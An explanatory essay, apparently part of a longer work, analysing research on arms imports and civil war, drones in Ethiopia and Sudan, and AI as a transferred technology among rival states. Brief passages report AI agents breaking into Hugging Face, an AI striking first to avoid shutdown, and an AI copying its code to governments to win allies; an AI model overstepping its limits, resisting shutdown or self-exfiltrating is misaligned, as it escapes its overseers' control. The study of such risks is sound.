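The data covered 137 countries from 1949 to 2013. A conflict counted as new if fighting between the government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people in a year, after at least two years without an outbreak of the same conflict. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) measures imports of major weapons by military capability, based on production costs, so a gift counts as much as a sale.

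The table shows the estimated chance of a new conflict in a year with no arms imports and in a year with the highest arms imports in the sample. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the change in the risk score that the model converts into a probability.

| Type of country | No imports | Highest imports | Change in probability | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
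| High risk | 59% | 80% | 21 points | 0.61 |
| Low risk | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 0.61 |

The high-risk country is an extreme case. It is poor and mountainous, with a weak state, a partly democratic government, recent political upheaval, a civil conflict within the past five years, a dispute with another country and a large population excluded from power. The low-risk country resembles Denmark since 1991.

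Pamp and colleagues conclude that arms imports do not cause civil war by themselves, but raise the risk substantially where conditions already favour it. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The same imports raise the risk score by 0.61 in both countries, but the probability changes far more in the high-risk country because the model converts scores into probabilities along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat near zero. The model does not allow arms to affect the score more in high-risk countries than in low-risk ones, so any effect would have produced a contrast like this. Proportionally, risk rises more in the low-risk country, almost sevenfold.

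In practice, arms imports still matter more in unstable countries, because a rise in risk from 59 to 80 percent would cause many wars, while a sevenfold rise in a tiny risk causes few. But the study does not show any reason for this difference beyond the countries' starting levels of risk.

One published figure also overstates the effect. Pamp and colleagues write that an extra 2.7 million of SIPRI's units raises the risk by 2.3 percentage points in the high-risk country. At that rate, average annual imports of about 195 million would add more than 160 points to a probability that cannot exceed 100. Because the model uses the logarithm of imports, the 2.3-point increase actually requires imports to become 2.7 times as large, for example by rising from 195 to about 530 million. In a country like Angola, the same increase in imports adds about 1.3 points.

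A study with a different instrument supports the main finding. Mehltretter reports that Magesan and Swee used price changes caused by American inflation to study US arms sales to 191 countries between 1970 and 2008. They found that larger sales raised the risk of conflict in the buyer's country.

Neither result rules out deterrence. Pamp and colleagues point out that their instrument captures the effect of weapons bought for reasons unrelated to civil war, and that weapons bought specifically to deter rebels might work better. They also cannot tell who attacks first. The figures are equally consistent with rebels striking before they become too weak and with a government attacking because it now expects to win.

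### Why small arms gave a different result

Mehltretter studied arms imports in 146 countries from 1993 to 2014. Imports of major weapons, such as tanks and aircraft, again raised the risk of a new conflict. Imports of small arms, such as rifles and machine guns, had no clear effect in some models and lowered the risk in others, even though small arms probably kill more people in civil wars than major weapons do.

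Mehltretter explains the difference with a version of Powell's bargaining model. Any weapon the government acquires shifts power away from its opponents. But small arms are cheap, so they take little money away from other uses, and the police need them as much as the army does. A state that can keep order and collect taxes has more to offer its opponents in a deal. If this second effect is large enough, acquiring more small arms could make civil war less likely.

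The evidence that small-arms imports have a protective effect is suggestive at best. In the model with instruments, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of small-arms imports lowers the risk by 2.5 points, compared with only 0.3 points without instruments. Governments that import many rifles also tend to import many tanks, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Mehltretter introduced the instruments, both estimates grew but in opposite directions, as can happen when two causes are closely related.

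Mehltretter also overstates the effect of a 25 percent increase in small-arms imports, reporting that it would lower the risk by 9 to 12 points in Turkey, Sudan, India and Pakistan. With the estimated coefficient, such an increase could lower the risk by no more than about 0.8 points in any country. The published figures seem to describe a 25 percent increase in the logarithm of imports, which corresponds to a many-fold increase in the imports themselves.

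These results do not contradict what happened in Enga. Mehltretter used recorded imports and counted only conflicts in which the government was one of the sides. The young men of Enga fought other clans, often with rifles from the police and army, and a rifle that helps the police keep order can undermine it once an officer has sold it.

### Large deliveries to African governments

*Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, a working paper by Balestra and Caruso (2026), also studies sub-Saharan Africa, but with a stricter method than Craft and Smaldone used. It covers 46 countries from 1960 to 2022 and compares each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences between countries such as Botswana and Sudan cannot produce the result. It counts a conflict as new only after three years without one.

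In the average year, a country at peace had a 3.2 percent chance of a new conflict. In years when a country received about 2.7 times its usual deliveries of major weapons, the chance was about 1.3 percentage points higher. Small deliveries had no clear effect. The estimate hardly changed when Balestra and Caruso left out any single country, so the result does not depend on one unusual war.

The researchers tried several instrumental variables, but these were too weak to separate the effect of arms imports on conflict from governments' buying arms because they expected conflict, so they relied on timing instead. Arms deliveries in the two years after a given year did not predict whether a conflict started in that year. This counts against a long-run trend in which arms imports and conflict rose together, and makes it less likely that the result comes from governments rearming after a war has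 begun. It does little to rule out the possibility that governments expected conflict and took delivery before the fighting started.

Timing is another weakness. The link is strongest for deliveries in the same calendar year as the outbreak and unclear for deliveries the year before. If a war starts in March and tanks arrive in June, both appear under the same year in annual data. Balestra and Caruso reply that major weapons usually arrive years after a government orders them, which is often true but not in an emergency. They concede that they have not excluded reverse causation, although they claim in their conclusion that timing removes the problem.

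The estimate also depends on how researchers count years of war. If they record each year of an ongoing war as a year without a new conflict, heavy wartime arms imports become associated with an absence of conflict. In Balestra and Caruso's data, this lowers the estimate from 1.3 points to 0.9. Such differences may partly explain why older work disagrees, such as Suzuki's study of 100 countries from 1956 to 1998, which found no link between major arms imports and the start of civil wars. The type of weapon also matters, as the contrast between tanks and rifles shows. The best evidence indicates that large deliveries of major weapons to governments moderately raise the risk of civil war, but no study has fully ruled out the possibility that governments buy the weapons because they expect war.

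### Longer wars or deadlier ones

Once a war has begun, more arms for the government could shorten it by forcing the rebels to give up, or prolong it by encouraging the government to refuse a deal. Mehltretter's review of the research finds both effects. Moore concluded in 2012 that governments importing more major weapons fought longer wars. But Moore used a single observation for each war and did not distinguish between rebel groups. Also, a government that expects a long war will probably order more weapons.

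Mehltretter and Thurner followed each pair of government and rebel group from year to year, using an instrument similar to the one in the work on new conflicts. They found that imports of major weapons shortened wars against weaker rebels in areas far from the capital. They argue that each side keeps fighting until its losses exceed what it hopes to win. Aircraft and armoured vehicles let a government inflict losses in places it could not otherwise reach, so a weak rebel group gives up sooner. By this reasoning, wars last longest when the opponents are well matched.

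More weapons can also make each month of fighting deadlier. Mehrl and Thurner (2020), as summarised by Mehltretter, found that government imports of both small arms and major weapons increased battle deaths, but only when the rebels were at least as strong as the government. Extra weapons made no clear difference against weaker rebels, who tend to avoid open battle. Small arms may therefore leave the chance of war unchanged or even reduce it, but still increase deaths if war breaks out.

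Weapons that increase the number of people killed each year in a war can still reduce the total killed if they shorten the war. For example, a war that kills 1,000 people a year for five years kills 5,000. If more weapons raise the rate to 1,500 a year but end the war in two years, it kills 3,000. Mehltretter found some evidence that imports of major weapons can reduce the total number killed before a war ends. Most other studies look at either length or intensity, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

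### Weapons that reach both sides

Researchers know far less about rebels' weapons. SIPRI records fewer than four transfers of major weapons to armed groups a year, and Mehrl and Thurner had only a rough ranking of how strong each group was compared with the government. Mehltretter therefore helped assemble a new dataset from news reports and other public sources. It contains 10,665 entries on rebel groups that fought between 1991 and 2018, but the researchers found nothing on 75 of the 345 groups.

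Most rebel groups had plenty of small arms and explosives but few major weapons. More groups than expected had light weapons such as portable anti-aircraft missiles. Rebels get most of their arms from captured government stocks or foreign backers, so weapons shipped to a government can end up with the rebels fighting it.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength.

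| Deliveries | Government strength | Rebel strength | Government's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 to the government | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 to the government, of which rebels capture 1 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 to each side | 7 | 4 | 64% |

In the third row, the government is worse off than if it had received nothing. In the last row, equal help makes the two sides more evenly matched because it adds proportionally more to the weaker one. If evenly matched sides fight longer, foreign powers that match each other's deliveries may prolong the war without wanting to.

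Mehltretter cites research by Sawyer and colleagues which found that foreign money and weapons for rebels prolong civil wars, while foreign troops fighting alongside the rebels shorten them. Weapons may let a group keep fighting without making it strong enough to win.

### Drones and the government's monopoly on air power

Pamp and colleagues observe that the government usually controls all the major weapons before a civil war starts. Aircraft were especially hard for rebels to match because they need trained pilots, runways and constant maintenance. Armed drones made air power much cheaper for both sides.

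Governments were the first to benefit from armed drones. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone carries small guided bombs, can stay in the air for most of a day, and costs a few million dollars, far less than a modern fighter jet. Turkey and China sold armed drones to African governments, including those of Ethiopia, Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso. Iran supplied others.

The monopoly then weakened in two ways. Foreign governments provided large drones in support of some armed groups. In Libya in 2019 and 2020, the United Arab Emirates used Chinese-made drones to support the commander Khalifa Haftar, who was besieging Tripoli, and Turkey sent TB2 drones to the government defending the city. Other groups built their own. Jihadists in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, attach explosives to small commercial drones. These have a short range and carry little, but they can hit an army outpost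 that cannot shoot them down.

### Ethiopia

The war between Ethiopia's federal government and the forces of its northern region, Tigray, began in November 2020. A year later, Tigrayan forces had advanced to within about 200 km of the capital, Addis Ababa. By then the government had acquired armed drones from Turkey, China and Iran. Drone strikes on vehicles and supply lines helped stop the advance, and in December 2021 the Tigrayans withdrew to Tigray.

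Drones were probably important here because the Tigrayans had a long supply route along exposed roads and few defences against air attack. But the government had also recruited large numbers of new soldiers, so the retreat does not show what drones could have done alone. Heavy fighting resumed in August 2022, and the two sides made peace that November, after Ethiopian and Eritrean ground troops had advanced into Tigray.

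Since 2023 the same government has used drones against the Fano militias in the neighbouring Amhara region. These fighters are more scattered and live among the population, so they offer fewer targets than a column of trucks. More than two years of strikes did not defeat them.

### Sudan

In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a powerful paramilitary group. They had quarrelled over how quickly the RSF should merge into the army. The dispute fits the commitment problem well, since the RSF would have had no way to enforce the army's promises after giving up its own command. Drones did not cause the quarrel, and most known drone deliveries came after the fighting started.

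At the start of Sudan's civil war, only the army had an air force. It later acquired Iranian and Turkish drones, which helped it recover ground around the capital, Khartoum. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) also obtained long-range drones. The UN has an arms embargo on Darfur, the RSF's home region. In early 2024, a UN panel of experts judged reports that the United Arab Emirates was arming the RSF to be credible, though the Emirates deny it.

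Both sides have won important battles since they acquired drones. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, that October. Neither victory ended the war, which is unsurprising because drones can destroy vehicles and depots but cannot occupy or govern a city. An opponent can also disperse its forces, jam the drones' signals, shoot them down or buy its own. Drones are most likely to be decisive when one side has them and the other is exposed and undefended, as the Tigrayans were in late 2021. That advantage seldom lasts if another foreign supplier is willing to help the losing side.

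Drones also make it easier for foreign governments to take part. A supplier can send aircraft, spare parts and technicians at little risk to its own pilots or soldiers, and it can deny its role more easily than if it had sent troops. With few of its own people at risk, it also has less reason to press for peace. Sudan's war might have drawn in foreign backers even without drones, since both sides also wanted fuel, money and ordinary weapons.

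Both sides' drones have killed civilians, but it is hard to tell what share of the deaths they caused. Journalists and aid workers are more likely to hear of a strike on a town market than of killings in a remote village. Counts of people killed in attacks also leave out those who died of hunger or disease because of the war.

Drones may also have killed more people than they added to the death toll. Some of the strikes may have replaced shelling or bombing by aircraft, and the RSF killed large numbers of civilians at close range when it took El Fasher. Drones have more clearly spread the danger to places far from the front. In May 2025 they struck Port Sudan, where many displaced people and aid agencies had taken refuge.

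## Advanced AI as the technology transferred

Drone use in Sudan depends on aircraft, spare parts and technicians from abroad, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy once its developer has published it. A group with the computers to run the model can keep using it even if the developer later regrets publishing it.

The claim about technology transfer fits two situations involving AI. In the first, which is already happening, less equipped states, militias or gangs acquire AI systems that a company or a well-equipped state sells, gives away or fails to guard. In the second, an AI system much more capable than any human gives humanity weapons, medicines or machines that people could not have developed themselves for a very long time. Humanity is then the recipient society and states are its rival groups, so a war between states counts as internal conflict.

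Neither situation is the same as an AI fighting or ruling humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats loss of control as potentially the worst danger of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes how people might fear that an AI was gaining an advantage over them while the AI expected them to shut it down, giving both a reason to strike first. That would be a conflict between supplier and recipient, as in colonial conquest, so the history of how recipients fought one another is poor evidence about it.

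An AI could blur the line between internal conflict and war with an outside power by choosing human allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Colonial powers also armed native allies for their own purposes, and those wars were hard to classify.

### Testing the four premises

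The premise that transfer is rapid holds better for access to AI than for its use. Anyone can download a published model within hours, but an army may need years to change how it fights. Rules are also slow to develop. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to work out how to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

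The argument assumes that rivals have no common authority over them, which is true in some recipient societies but not others. Two towns with unequal AI will not go to war in a country with working courts and police. But the assumption holds in many places. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. The argument therefore applies best to fragile states, which are also the least likely to have the chips, electricity and engineers to make full use of AI.

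When an AI shares technology, the first premise is almost true by definition. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. How uneven access would be depends on whom the AI chose to help and who could build what it designed.

States also have no authority above them to settle their disputes. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, in large part because each could have destroyed the other. Deterrence partly took the place of such an authority. A technology transfer that removed deterrence would therefore be more dangerous than one that made every state richer.

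### How AI differs from muskets and crops

The table compares AI with three earlier transfers. Users reach a closed model through an interface that its developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

| | Muskets among the Māori | Sweet potato among the Enga | Tanks and aircraft | Closed AI model | Open-weight AI model |
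|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Under 30 years | Generations | Often years from order to delivery | Immediate, if the supplier allows it | Immediate |
| Can recipients copy it? | No | Yes, by planting it | Rarely | Not directly | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Upkeep | Powder and repairs | Land and labour | Fuel, parts, trained crews | Fees | Chips and electricity |
| Supplier's control afterwards | Little | None | Some, through parts | Strong | None over existing copies |
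| Can it act by itself? | No | No | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |

As with the sweet potato, nobody can cut off the supply of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting websites can take models down, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies people already have. Developers also cannot make people install a correction, so a flaw in a popular model can persist wherever people use it.

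The supplier of a closed model has more power over its customers than any musket trader had, because it can watch how they use the model and withdraw it from one side in the middle of a war. This could restrain fighting or determine who wins.

Low running costs weaken one of the mechanisms that linked guns to war, which was taking captives to pay for more guns. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a long simulated cyberattack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt cost about $85 with each of two closed models, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. At these prices, nobody needs to take captives to pay for AI. A closer parallel to the gun-slave cycle would be a gang that used AI to steal money and spent it on more computing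 power.

The last row of the table has no precedent in this history. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems can knowingly violate the rules their designers set. Among the Enga, rifles made truces fragile by increasing the number of men who could break them. Autonomous weapons could also make truces fragile, because they could break one without anyone deciding to fight. Suppose that each of 1,000 such weapons has a one-in-10,000 chance per season of attacking without orders. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one attack in a season is about 10 percent. If they all run the same model, they may fail together, which would make attacks rarer but much larger.

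### How long a lead in AI lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. In a comparison it published in May 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The gap in cyber skills seems somewhat longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026 for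 GLM-5.3. Because the models and tests differ, this estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

A comparison in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate these lags by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could really be nearly eight. The comparison relies on imperfect data, and some of the difference may arise because testers ran the open models through outside companies that degraded their performance.

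A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested whether Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did not refuse to help but could not complete the hardest levels of the test.

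A group only a few months behind the leaders can have much less capable AI, because the leaders' AI keeps improving. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months. If a group is always six months behind, its AI can only complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's can (2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8). If the doubling time were a year, its tasks would be about 70 percent as long.

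This changes how the commitment problem applies. In the earlier bargaining example, the stronger side attacked when its lead was about to end but accepted a deal when its lead was permanent. Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets lasted perhaps seven years, until their rivals had armed. A steady lead in AI is closer to the permanent one, because whoever is ahead today expects to be ahead next year and so has less reason to fight now. But exclusive use of a particular ability does run out quickly. If a closed model finds a way into a rival's power grid, its owner may have only months before the rival can find and repair the same flaw.

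AISI emphasises that defenders can also use those months to prepare. They may have little time, however. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

All these figures compare models. A group's lead in war also depends on how many copies it can run and on its drones, soldiers and electricity, so two armies with the same model can still be very unequal.

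### What conflict zones have passed on so far

Kempkey and colleagues look mostly at the reverse effect, how wars could affect the dangers of AI. Research on AI and war has concentrated on great powers such as the United States and China. Kempkey's team asks whether other wars, including civil wars and proxy wars, could be at least a tenth as important for catastrophic risk. They consider three disasters that such wars might make more likely: war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI.

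They draw a causal model for each disaster, break the first two into factors that multiply together, and use published research to judge which way each factor is likely to move. For terrorism the formula is

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity.

They use British intelligence's terms for probability, in which "likely or probable" means a 55 to 75 percent chance. They conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm from terrorism, mainly because fighters learn skills in war that make later attacks more likely to succeed, and because AI makes attacks easier to plan.

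Kempkey and colleagues' most useful finding for technology transfer is that what fighters have brought out of wars so far is human skill. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and there were 260 in the first half of 2023. Members of Latin American cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly attack drones, though the attacks had begun to increase before those reports. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had been making its own drones since 2019. These transfers involved equipment and know-how, such as how to evade an enemy's defences. Kempkey and colleagues had not yet seen AI capabilities spread by the same routes.

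This suggests that a downloaded model is less useful to a militia than one would expect from its test scores, because someone still has to know how to fight with it. But AI might eventually teach some of that knowledge. A manual cannot answer questions or adapt its instructions to the materials at hand, and a human instructor might be an informer. Kempkey and colleagues think AI removes both problems for people planning attacks. They also cite a review of publicly known cases, in which generative AI had given terrorists nothing that would have been hard to get elsewhere.

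For war between great powers, they use the formula

risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers back opposite sides × chance of escalation × chance that nobody stops it.

The obvious objection is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was serious but leaders contained it, partly because they had hours to decide and could deny what their proxies did. AI could take away both advantages. The Cold War record does not settle how serious the risk was. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 5 percent chance of escalating, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that none did, and at 1 percent each, that chance would be 67 percent.

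Kempkey and colleagues' probabilities measure their confidence that a risk will rise, but not the size of the increase. Every conclusion assumes that weaker states and armed groups obtain highly capable AI, which may happen slowly or not at all. The spread of AI appears in several of the causal chains, so adding them up could count it twice. The researchers often use the rating "somewhat likely", which is missing from the intelligence scale they adopted, so readers cannot tell what range it covers. Because they take the wars as given, the paper offers little evidence on whether sharing AI would cause more of them.

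### Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

Rendall and colleagues are concerned with states that build AI themselves, but a state about to receive powerful AI from a supplier would alarm its rivals for the same reasons. Of their three risks, war is the one that most resembles the cases in this history. (The others are losing the race and losing control of AI.)

AI could lead to war through misjudgement, because it is harder for governments to measure than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. It could also cause a very large shift in power, because the leading state might quickly gain a decisive advantage if AI systems become good at improving AI.

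They nevertheless give reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm leaders just as much. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

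In Powell's model, the more a war would destroy, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. If a nuclear war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, the threshold for war is above 100 percentage points, which no shift can reach. If an attack on a data centre would destroy 5 percent, the threshold is only about 5 points. These numbers are only a guide, because the model assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, which a raid on a data centre would not. They suggest that a deliberate nuclear attack is unlikely, and that the more realistic danger is an attack that its planners wrongly expect to stay limited.

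### A missile defence for one state, then for all

Suppose a highly capable AI offers one state a missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report a worry, in the debate over superintelligence, that AI could design a defence good enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. They also report James Fearon's doubt that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure.

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have 1,000 nuclear warheads each. A surprise attack by A would destroy 90 percent of B's warheads on the ground, leaving 100 for retaliation. A will not attack if it expects at least 20 to reach it. If only A has the new defence, which stops 90 percent of incoming warheads, just 10 would reach it, too few to deter an attack. If B has the defence too, A's first strike would destroy only 9 percent of B's warheads. B could then retaliate with 910, of which 91 would reach A, so A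 will not attack.

| Who has the defence | B's warheads left after A strikes first | Number that reach A | Does B still deter A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| A only | 100 | 10 | No |
| Both | 910 | 91 | Yes |

The defence would let through 100 warheads against B's full arsenal. It ends deterrence only when combined with a surprise attack. A may honestly want it for protection, but B has to plan for what A could do with it.

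The most dangerous time may be while A is still building. B can still retaliate but expects to lose that ability soon. A nuclear attack would be suicidal, so B would be more likely to sabotage the project, add warheads or find ways around the defence. It might also arrange to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, before A could destroy them. Rendall and colleagues note that automated launch decisions might appeal to states that are losing ground, and a false alarm could then start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. If Fearon is right about countermeasures, B is safer than it thinks, but it may still take these steps.

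If the AI instead gives the same defence to both states at once, deterrence still works as long as the defence is not too good, which supports the intuition that equal access is safer. But if the defence stops 99 percent of warheads, only about ten get through in either direction. Nuclear weapons then deter nobody, and a state that had relied on them to hold off a neighbour with a larger army is exposed to invasion. States without nuclear weapons gain, because nobody can threaten them with a missile attack. Giving all recipients the same technology can therefore still shift the balance of power if they were unequal in other ways.

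An equal offer may not give both states equal access either. If the AI publishes a design that A can build in one year and B in three, A will be the only state with a defence for two years. The AI could avoid this by delivering finished systems to both states on the same day, but each would still have to trust that its rival had not received a better version.

The AI might keep a switch that could turn off the defence of any state that attacked another. This would supply the common authority that states lack and might well prevent war. It would also let the AI govern the most important decisions states make, so the experiment would no longer test technology transfer alone.

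### Slow adoption, growth and defence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor most directly challenge the premise that the transfer would be rapid. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised production around them. If AI spreads the same way, governments will have time to write rules, and rivals will have time to adjust to small shifts in power.

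The finding that conflict zones have mostly passed on human skill supports this view. But people at war adopt technology faster than factory owners do. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war in Ukraine shortened the development of new drone systems from years to months. Slow adoption is also reassuring only if it is equally slow everywhere. If rich states take five years to put AI to full use and poor ones take twenty-five, uneven access lasts for two decades.

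AI might also make war less attractive by making people richer, a possibility Rendall and colleagues mention. As with better crops, this depends on wages rising by more than the value of what a group could seize. If AI does most of the work and the income goes to whoever owns the land, mines and data centres, people would have less to lose by fighting, and the owners' property would be more valuable to seize. The distribution of the gains within a country may then matter more for peace than their size.

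A more promising idea is that AI could help states keep their promises. It could monitor arms control agreements, and Rendall and colleagues suggest it could also allow countries to make binding commitments. This would remove the commitment problem. But nobody has yet shown how to build an AI that both sides of a serious conflict would trust to enforce a deal.

Some transfers make a rival safer without making it stronger. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have a similar reason to share methods for keeping AI under human control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI.

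Open-weight models can also help defenders. They give a poor state or a hospital a tool that no foreign supplier can take away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because the same model may help a software company with skilled staff defend itself while putting a clinic without such staff in danger.

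### How far the Musket Wars resemble a race for AI

People who debate the risks of AI sometimes cite the Musket Wars as a precedent. In one version of the argument, European conquest shows that a few outsiders with better technology and knowledge can overwhelm a large society, as AI systems might overwhelm humanity. In this version, the Musket Wars are evidence that people who foresee such a change can benefit from it, because the tribes that armed first could expand by defeating their enemies, even though the bloodshed left Māori as a whole worse off.

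This combines two analogies. European conquest corresponds to an AI taking power over humans, while the Musket Wars correspond to humans fighting one another with the AI they have received, so evidence for one analogy does not support the other.

Arming early was only partly beneficial. Ngāpuhi gained captives but little land, and soon came under attack. Some other tribes kept the land they took, but partly because of how a colonial court later set boundaries. Similarly, how much a state benefits from leading in AI might depend on decisions that others make later.

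The argument about individual gain and collective loss is more persuasive. Refusing muskets did not stop a tribe's neighbours from buying them, so each tribe had reason to arm even if all would have been safer without guns. States that believe they are in a race for AI face the same pressure. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet, and fear that American talk of a race could lead it to start.

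The case differs from advanced AI in other ways. Muskets changed little during the wars, so latecomers could catch up completely, whereas AI keeps improving. No tribe had a weapon that could destroy its enemy even after losing a battle, as nuclear states do. Historical comparisons may not apply to superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

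The comparison is most useful for predicting how people behave when they expect a rival to arm, because fear, revenge and the wish for an easy victory do not depend on the weapon, and least useful for predicting how long a lead will last or who will end up controlling the technology.

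## Choosing what to transfer, to whom and how fast

A supplier can rarely settle disputes within the society it supplies, but it can decide what to send, who gets it first and how quickly. The table lists six options, each of which addresses only some of the causes of internal conflict.

| Option | Mechanism it addresses | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Every mechanism that depends on the new technology | No other supplier | Others sell, an old imbalance stays in place, and people lose the benefits |
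| Supply one group | Rivalry without a common authority | A group that can absorb its rivals and govern them | Rivals find their own supplier, or the winner rules brutally |
| Supply all at once | Uneven access | The same delivery date and the same ability to use the goods | Groups were unequal in other ways, or young men defy their elders |
| Send civil or defensive goods first | Power shifts and fear | Goods that are hard to use in an attack | Fighters find a use for them, or a shield makes attacking safer |
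| Keep access revocable | Power shifts and misuse | Monitoring, and goods that stop working without the supplier | Recipients copy the goods, or the supplier uses the threat of withdrawal to control them |
| Build institutions first | Loss of customary restraint, broken promises | Time, and authorities that people trust | Armed men ignore the institutions, as young Enga men ignored the village courts, or people die waiting |

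Speed matters for most of these options because several small shifts in power are less likely to cause a war than one large one. But to divide a transfer into safe instalments, the supplier would have to know how much each shipment changes each side's chances of winning, which even the recipients may not know. A slow schedule makes more sense for rifles than for medicines. People die when medicines are delayed, and antibiotics have little short-term effect on who would win a battle.

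### The Brussels Act of 1890

In 1890 seventeen states, most of them European, signed the Brussels Conference Act, a treaty against the African slave trade. In Article VIII they blamed firearms for slave raiding and for "internal wars between the native tribes". They banned imports of rifles and other modern guns into a zone from latitude 20° north to 22° south, which covered most of sub-Saharan Africa. Traders could still sell flintlock muskets and common gunpowder under some conditions.

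The ban exempted the signatories' own forces, which were then conquering the zone. African armies with flintlocks faced breech-loading rifles and machine guns. Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession, and soldiers there used imported rifles to force villagers to collect rubber. Almost none of the African peoples in the zone had a say in the treaty.

The humanitarian case for the ban was at least partly sincere, since slave raiders did use guns and abolitionists had campaigned for years to stop them. But the ban also made conquest easier, so governments had no reason to ask whether a fairer rule would have protected people better. No one can tell how far the ban reduced internal wars, because colonial armies were suppressing African states and their wars in the same decades.

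Ethiopia shows what could happen when withholding weapons failed. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought rifles from French and other European dealers, and Italy had also supplied some. In 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa, and Ethiopia stayed independent. In the same decade Menelik used his guns to conquer southern neighbours, including the kingdoms of Wolaita and Kaffa. An effective ban might have spared these neighbours from Ethiopian conquest, but probably only by exposing the whole region to Italian conquest.

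### The arms embargo on Yugoslavia

In September 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole country. The federal government in Belgrade supported the ban, which did it little harm because the federal army already had large stocks of tanks and artillery. That army increasingly fought on the Serb side.

The embargo still applied to Bosnia after it became independent in 1992. When the federal army formally withdrew that May, it left many of its soldiers and most of their heavy weapons to the Bosnian Serbs. The Bosnian government had plenty of men but very few heavy weapons, so the embargo kept it weak even though the same rule applied to all sides.

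Bosnia's government asked the UN to lift the arms embargo so that it could arm itself. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers there, objected that more weapons would mean more killing. Their other argument follows from the commitment problem. If the Security Council announced that it would lift the embargo, Serb forces would have reason to attack before the new weapons arrived. That risk was real, but keeping the embargo did not protect civilians either. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

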